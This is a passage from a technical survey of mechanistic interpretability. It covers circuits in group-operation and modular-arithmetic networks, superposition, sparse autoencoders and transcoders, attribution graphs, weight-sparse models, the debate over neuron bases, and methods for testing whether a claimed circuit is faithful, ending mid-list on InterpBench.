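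The ReLU turns the −4 into 0, so this neuron alone could not distinguish the first row from the last. A second neuron with all the signs reversed separates them. There are 25 combinations of item and position, and the answers for all 25 together identify any of the 120 rearrangements. The sets of rearrangements that share a value are called *cosets*, which gives the account its name.

Stander and colleagues took the disagreement as a warning that, even for such a simple task, it is "incredibly difficult" to interpret a network and be confident in the result.

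Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that connects the two explanations. The standard representation's matrices permute a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, just as the group permutes five items. Each neuron compares one vector from this set with another, and the 25 possible pairs match the 25 combinations of item and position. Chughtai and colleagues' matrices and Stander and colleagues' cosets are therefore partial descriptions of the same weights.

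To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to try to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. With their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to test every input. They could not prove any useful minimum with only the earlier explanations. This suggests that both earlier explanations left out something important, even though each had passed its own experimental tests. The new explanation is also incomplete, because it gave no such guarantee for the other 55%.

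### Multiplication looks disordered until the numbers change places

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, extended the Fourier analysis to other operations, using one-layer transformers and the modulus 97. The embedding for subtraction had a few strong frequencies, much like the one for addition. The embedding for multiplication used all frequencies about equally, with larger cosine than sine components. The network seemed to have learned something much more complicated for multiplication, and Furuta and colleagues did not try to derive an exact algorithm.

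Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the complexity came from the order of the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is its *discrete logarithm*. For example, $3^{12}$ leaves a remainder of 2 and $3^8$ leaves a remainder of 7. Adding the exponents gives $3^{20}$, which leaves a remainder of 14, the product of 2 and 7. Multiplying these numbers modulo 113 is therefore the same as adding their exponents modulo 112.

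A network can use this by representing each number as a wave in its exponent. But the exponents of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 12, 1 and 24, so a smooth wave in the exponent looks like noise when the numbers are in their usual order. Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture and settings as the original addition model, then applied the Fourier transform to its representations of the numbers, both in their usual order and in order of exponent.

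| | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in a few frequencies (Gini coefficient, from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | None | 2, 8, 47 and 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The wave at frequency 56 is 1 when the exponent is even and −1 when it is odd, so it shows whether a number is a perfect square modulo 113. The product of two squares is a square, and so is the product of two non-squares, just as 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) both equal 1.

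Nguyen reports similar results for ten primes from 59 to 113, and for about 80% of the random starting points for the prime 113, but does not explain the other 20%. Nguyen also relies on patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations like those that confirmed the addition algorithm. The evidence is strong that the network represents numbers by their exponents, but weaker that it then follows every step of the clock algorithm. The middle steps most need testing, given the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms.

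Furuta and colleagues were right that multiplication uses every frequency when the numbers are in their usual order. The weights contain the same information when the numbers are ordered by exponent, but only then is the algorithm readable. Trying many ways of arranging the data risks finding a pattern by chance, but the risk is small here because the task determines the exponents. Using a base other than 3 would only relabel the frequencies, leaving the same number of strong ones.

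The choice of coordinates also affects what an ablation can test. Removing one ordinary frequency from the multiplication network would damage a small part of every wave it uses, so no frequency would seem to matter much. With the numbers ordered by exponent, a researcher could remove one complete wave. Researchers can use group theory to choose coordinates for modular arithmetic, but it is not a comparable guide to the activations of a model trained on English text.

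## Choosing the units a circuit is made of

Most of the GPT-2 circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP layers. These are few enough to patch one at a time, but a single head can have several functions, as head 1.4 does in the docstring circuit. Identifying an MLP layer as part of a circuit also doesn't explain what the layer computes. Researchers can use smaller units instead, but each kind has its own difficulty.

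| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 156 | One unit can have several functions |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | Many seem to respond to unrelated inputs |
| Learned features | 589,824 in the example below | They belong to a second model that only approximates the first |
| Single weights | 124 million | Few are readable unless training removes most of the others |

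### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to inputs that seem unrelated. The best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anyone who labelled it a car detector would mispredict its activity on pictures of cats, and a circuit that included it under that label would contain the same mistake.

The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a car) than it has neurons. Each feature would correspond to a direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles to each other.

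Suppose that a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It could use the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. All three features change the first neuron's activation, so that neuron is polysemantic. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction:

| Features present | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
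|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only feature 1 is present, a ReLU removes the two false readings. When features 1 and 2 are both present, they interfere, and each reading is half what it should be. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also works better in more dimensions. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically have a dot product of about 0.036, so the stream has room for far more than 768 nearly perpendicular directions.

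Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other causes of polysemantic neurons, the simplest being perpendicular features that do not line up with the neurons. If two features have the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both neurons respond to both features, although there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Rotating the axes can separate these two features, but not three features in two dimensions.

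### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to describe a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $x$. In its basic form, training minimises

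$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ accurate, and the second keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a *learned feature*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

An SAE that used the three directions above, with no biases, would reconstruct any single feature exactly but return a vector of half the right length when two features were present. Errors like this can add up to a large loss of performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted into its residual stream usually predicted no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

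A *transcoder* has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. It can therefore replace the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains. The encoder determines when a transcoder feature becomes active, and the decoder determines the feature's effect. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

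### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build *attribution graphs*, which trace how learned features lead to the output on one prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record its attention weights, the divisors in its normalisation layers, and the transcoder features that are active at each position.
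2. Replace the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term that makes up the difference. On this prompt, the resulting *local replacement model* gives the same output as the original.
3. Hold the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values. The path from one feature's output to another feature's input is now linear.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the input of every later one, and to the logits.
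5. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the logits. The rest form the graph, along with the input tokens and error terms.

The contribution in the fourth step is

$$d_s^\top\, J\, e_t$$

as Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) write it in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. Here $d_s$ is what the source feature adds to the residual stream, $e_t$ is the target feature's encoder vector, and $J$ combines all the linear paths between them. Suppose that the source has an activation of 2, and that a head at the target's position gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.6. If the head's OV matrix turns the source's decoder vector into one whose dot product with $e_t$ is 0.5, this path contributes $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

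Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moves but not why it attends where it does. In the Mary sentence, it could show information about "Mary" reaching the output through the name movers, but it would largely miss the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend. Later work also traces how features affect queries and keys, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these effects are usually spread over many heads.

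An attribution graph describes a mechanism for only one prompt. A different prompt activates other features and has other attention weights, so its graph can have different edges. Gao and colleagues describe connections between features that are calculated to hold for all prompts as too noisy to give clean circuits. To explain a behaviour, researchers therefore have to build graphs for many prompts, find the features that recur in the same role, and test them by intervening on the original model.

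### The greater-than task with learned features

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied this method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, for which Hanna and colleagues had already found a circuit by patching. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features per layer on 100 million tokens of web text. Its token accuracy was 59%, so replacing the MLP layers with it, without error terms, would change many predictions.

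The graph covers one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, the researchers took the 16 features that contributed most, which gave 160 before they removed duplicates. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and calculated each feature's direct effect on the logit of every possible end year. The table describes five of the features they selected as especially clear or interesting.

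| Feature | Start years for which it has an effect | Effect on the end year |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Most, with little difference between them | Favours years above about 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | Favours years from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Favours years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Favours low years over high ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Favours even years over odd ones |

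The other prompts show that feature 425104 can favour 62 even when the war started in 90, and that feature 349410 has an effect for only one start year. From the graph for 1711 alone, both could be mistaken for parts of a general comparison. Feature 402486 favours mostly wrong answers, yet it ranked 14th of 137 by influence. Feature 399423 seems to represent something broader than odd and even numbers, because it is also active just before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

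Goodfire found these features somewhat less clean than the neurons in the original circuit, and suggested that combining scores from several prompts might remove irrelevant features. Some features look like entries in a lookup table. GPT-2 small may itself work that way, since Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that it uses memorised lists of later years. But the transcoder is trained to use few features at a time, which could also produce such narrow features. The analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Goodfire calculated the effect of each feature alone and did not intervene on the model.

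### Training a model to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the need for a second model by training transformers whose own neurons have few connections. Their models resemble GPT-2, mostly with eight layers, and learned from Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They tightened this limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also limited activations at certain points in the model, keeping only about a quarter at each.

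They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to ablate as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node was one neuron or one channel (a number that a head or layer reads, computes or writes), and an edge was one nonzero weight. On average, the circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

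The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first number as its key. The query at the final position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second number to the final position, where its sign determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

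The four main components of this circuit (two neurons, a query–key channel and a value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Some but not all of the nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made this error. Adding unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. These tests are stronger evidence than circuit size, because the researchers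 used the proposed algorithm to predict mistakes on new inputs.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in their models, many circuit components were also connected to the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 such connections.

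A circuit in a sparse model also may not match one in an ordinary, dense model. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained *bridges*, which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce a single mark after a double one. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary.

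*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have a meaning of their own, which is not true of the dense models it tested.

### Making attention sparse after training

Draye and colleagues start from a trained model and remove connections between tokens rather than weights. They give each connection a gate, which is open with probability $\sigma(q_t \cdot k_s)$, where $q_t$ is the query of token $t$, $k_s$ is the key of token $s$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate sets that connection's attention weight to zero. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss close to a chosen target.

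In GPT-2 small, only 0.22% of the connections stayed active, and the target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. For a prompt that repeats a string of letters, 9 heads were enough to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across all the tasks and both models tested, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

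Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to read. In a graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Calculating which heads carry each edge took minutes instead of hours.

Besides removing unnecessary connections, the additional training may have changed the algorithm, so these circuits are evidence about the new model. Someone who wants to use them to explain the original GPT-2 would have to test them in that model.

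### The case for using neurons directly

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features were unfair to neurons. Those comparisons used an MLP layer's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect individual neurons to matter that doesn't apply to the individual numbers in the output.

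In a test on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. About 200 neurons, selected by relevance patching, were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction errors and the tendency of learned features to split one concept into several. But a small circuit can still be hard to read, since each of its neurons could respond to unrelated things.

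In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons do not mix unrelated features. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, worked with Olah on *Zoom In*, and he rejects that paper's interpretation of its evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it, but he now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he concluded that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape they share.

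He blames the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. When he first studied its last layer, almost no neurons were interpretable. After he retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and data the same, 99% to 100% were interpretable. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they combine unrelated concepts.

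For language models, Cammarata considers a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two *poles*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He explains many apparent mixtures as cases where a pole started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Whether this counts as one job or two is a matter of judgement, and he accepts that the percentages depend on where researchers set the thresholds.

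*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used that description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this is an easy comparison because even a vague description rules out most random text.

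In a harder test, the second model used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. After the neuron was ablated, substituting the simulated values repaired 73% of the maximum damage that any such substitution could repair. This result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they activate strongly, but Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, had found that the highest activations accounted for only a small percentage of a neuron's effect in the networks they studied. The inputs that caused weaker activations were also often very different from those that caused the highest ones.

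inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues used, their 7.8% of neurons kept excludes a shared expert that processes every token and that they had left intact. Including its neurons raises the figure to about 18%, although a better ranking reduces it to 12%.

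These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, because a model needs many more neurons to preserve its whole prediction than to choose between "is" and "are". They also show that a whole model would not be easy to understand even if its neurons were readable. They do not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

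Other critics object to how much Cammarata concludes. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, explained AlexNet, an older image classifier, more completely and understandably than its neurons did. That result fits the superposition account, but it also fits Cammarata's view that older architectures were unusually messy.

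Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" for both. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Part 2* reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

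Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be perpendicular. The connections between neurons could still be hard to read even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

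The strongest recent evidence for readable neurons comes from models much larger and newer than GPT-2 small, and it may not apply to GPT-2 small. Even if it does, naming the neurons would not complete the explanation. In GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, for instance, no single neuron compares the years.

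## Testing whether a claimed circuit is right

A circuit is a hypothesis about the model, whether it consists of heads, neurons or learned features. The easiest tests check whether it contains the right parts. Harder tests check whether those parts carry out the proposed algorithm. A proof can cover every input in a stated range.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, and let $F(M)$ be the average for the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

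- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- *Completeness*: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small. The circuit and the full model should respond alike to the same damage.
- *Minimality*: for every component $v$ of the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other circuit components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Each component should matter in at least one setting.

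Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either one is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. Someone finds only A and proposes it as the whole circuit.

| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit containing only A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |

This circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because B takes over in the full model when A is removed. A circuit with both heads meets all three criteria. Removing either head alone leaves the logit difference at 3, but removing A after B lowers it to 0, so A counts as necessary.

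The Mary circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, and every component passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps. When they built subsets step by step to maximise the gap, it reached 3.09. Removing such a subset can disable the circuit while the full model still does most of the task, or the reverse, and they did not find out why.

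They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some of the duplicates. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it would have looked better than the full circuit on that criterion alone. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete.

The formulas for completeness and minimality do not always match the ordinary meanings of those words. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, imagine a component that does the whole task, plus two others that always output 1 and −1 and cancel out. With zero ablation, removing either one of these two makes the answer wrong, so a circuit with all three components counts as minimal, even though removing both together would change nothing. A circuit that contains only one of the pair counts as incomplete, and removing that component makes it complete. Testing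 groups of components as well as single ones would reveal that the three-component circuit is not minimal. Resample ablation avoids both problems in this example, because it replaces a constant output with the same constant.

An automatic search can exploit cancellation on a larger scale. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that in a very big graph, one can get nearly any result from a tiny circuit by choosing to ablate important nodes whose effects cancel. The commenter suggests ablating nodes at random instead of all at once.

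### How much faithfulness depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind a faithfulness score:

- the size of the components;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it;
- whether to change the circuit or everything else.

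They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues had described the Mary circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads, which gave the figure of 87%. Ablating the edges outside the circuit instead raised the average to nearly 150%, according to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a shorter online account of the same work. Resampling activations rather than averaging them gave lower scores, as did ablating every token position rather than only those the circuit leaves out. The docstring circuit's score also fell sharply when the test used the token positions its discoverers had specified.

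Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few exceeded 10,000%, partly because dividing by a small logit difference can give a large percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues calculated their figure by dividing the circuit's average by the model's, which here gives 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it on hardly any individual prompt. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

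A score above 100% means the circuit doesn't match the full model, so it isn't an especially good result. For one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's. Adding more components brought this ratio closer to 1, though not steadily.

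Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, the Mary circuit has to include the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Both versions are valid, but a score of 87% means little unless the procedure is reported with it. The ablation does have to match how the circuit is specified, so a circuit specified as edges needs an edge ablation, and one specified at certain positions needs an ablation at those positions.

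### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality concern only which components belong to the circuit, so the scores would be the same even if the function of every head were described wrongly. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of the description. The researcher states what quantity each component computes, then replaces each component's activation with its activation on another input for which that quantity has the same value. If the description is right, the model's performance should not change.

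Suppose that a model receives three whole numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and reports whether their total is even or odd. Someone proposes this algorithm:

1. Component P adds $a$ and $b$.
2. Component Q adds $c$ to P's result.
3. The output reports whether Q's total is even.

For the input $(1, 2, 3)$, causal scrubbing works backwards from the output:

1. Q should hold 6, so choose another input with a total of 6, such as $(4, 0, 2)$, and build Q's activation to match that one.
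2. For this, P should hold 4 and the third number should be 2. Take P's value from an input such as $(1, 3, 9)$, and the third number from one such as $(7, 7, 2)$.
3. Fill every connection that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, such as a direct one from $b$ to Q, with activations from a random input.
4. Run the model on this mixture. The total is $4 + 2 = 6$, so the output should still be "even".

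Now suppose the hypothesis is wrong, and P holds only $a$ while $b$ reaches Q directly. The scrubbed model then adds 1, a random $b$ and 2, so it is right only about half the time.

Redwood Research reports the result as a share of the model's performance, where $L$ is the average loss:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random labels}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random labels}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

One test used a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The hypothesis scored 88% when it specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head, and 72% when it specified both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements,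 so the test exposes more of its errors.

The textbook circuit for induction heads did worse on the test. In a two-layer attention-only model, it recovered only 35% of the performance on ordinary web text where induction tends to help. The score rose to 86% after Redwood Research let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed information through additional routes, and treated three first-layer heads separately. The simple circuit explains the heads' behaviour well on repeated random tokens, but much less of it on real text.

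A false claim can still get a high score. In the addition example, P might record only whether $a+b$ is even. Any two inputs with equal sums also agree on that, so the claim that P holds the whole sum would pass. Leaving out components that hurt performance can also inflate the score, as it can with faithfulness. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried the method on artificial graphs with known answers. It recognised true hypotheses and measured how wrong some false ones were, but they also found limitations. The method can also require a lot of computation because, as Conmy and colleagues point out, the number of paths to scrub grows exponentially in a branching network.

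Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative. It gave mediocre results for the Mary circuit, and he doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Partly for this reason, his group stopped working on interpretability, and he now prefers to judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that the modular addition algorithm had held up well under causal scrubbing. The two judgements are compatible because the addition model is far simpler than GPT-2 small.

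### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not change the answer. An *interchange intervention* also allows replacements that should change the answer, and tests whether the answer changes as predicted. It is activation patching done twice, once in the model and once in the proposed algorithm. The model and the algorithm each run on a *base* input, with one value replaced by the corresponding value from a *source* input.

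In the addition example, take $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(3, 5, 1)$ as the source, and replace only P. The algorithm predicts a total of $8 + 3 = 11$, so the answer should change from "even" to "odd". If P holds only $a$, the model instead computes $3 + 2 + 3 = 8$ and still answers "even".

The share of base and source pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

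$$\Pr_{b,s}\bigl[\,\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, P) = \mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, P')\,\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $H$ the proposed algorithm, $b$ the base and $s$ the source, and $P'$ is the step that $P$ is supposed to carry out.

The method belongs to a theory called causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm accurately summarises a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the replacements in causal scrubbing as a special case, in which the base and source agree on the quantity in question. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest standard and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The ranking has exceptions, because each kind of test accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Neither test could show whether P holds the whole sum or only whether the sum is even, because the difference never affects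 the output. They could if the model output the sum itself.

### Learned directions and dormant pathways

Interchange interventions work only if the researcher already knows which part of the model to swap, a limitation that Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. A quantity may also be spread over many neurons. One solution is to use gradient descent to search for a direction in activation space for which swapping only the activation's component along that direction gives the predicted answers.

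Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, object that such a search can find a direction the model does not use. Imagine an activation with two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but no later component reads it. The second would change the answer, but it is 0 on every real input. The base activation is $(-1, 0)$ and the source activation is $(1, 0)$. Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect. Swapping along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

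$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{-1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the answer changes. The diagonal appears to carry the information, but the swap has turned a difference the model ignores into a signal along a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found such directions for the Mary task and for factual recall. They also presented a direction for the Mary task that fits the known circuit, and they did not reject the method altogether.

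Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. A direction can have a part that later layers ignore and still carry the right information. They attributed the reported illusions to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether an ignored part is enough to discredit a direction. It is more informative to remove the ignored part and see whether the effect survives, and to compare the patched activation with activations on ordinary inputs. In the example, removing the ignored part leaves only the second coordinate. Swapping that coordinate has no effect, and no ordinary input gives it a value of 1.

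### Compiling a transformer from a known program

Researchers cannot tell how reliable any of these tests is without some models whose algorithm they already know. Published circuits are imperfect references, so Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring a new circuit's faithfulness instead of its overlap with an older one. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, took a more direct approach and wrote a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs use RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can compute. Tracr compiles them in six steps:

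1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List all the values that each variable can take.
3. Turn operations on a single token into MLP blocks, and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, and connect the blocks.
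6. Convert the result into ordinary weight matrices.

One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", an MLP layer marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1. A head then attends equally to all tokens so far and averages their marks, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction.

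Even when the program is known, the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered compiled circuits poorly when it used corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues traced the problem in the "x" program to an edge that carries only token positions to the attention head. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys the information. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by the same kind of ablation that the searches used, and made all the searches work on edges, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

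### Training a model around a planted circuit

Compiled models look little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained transformers by gradient descent to contain a chosen circuit. Training penalises a model for three things:

- giving a wrong answer;
- responding to an interchange intervention differently from the planted algorithm;
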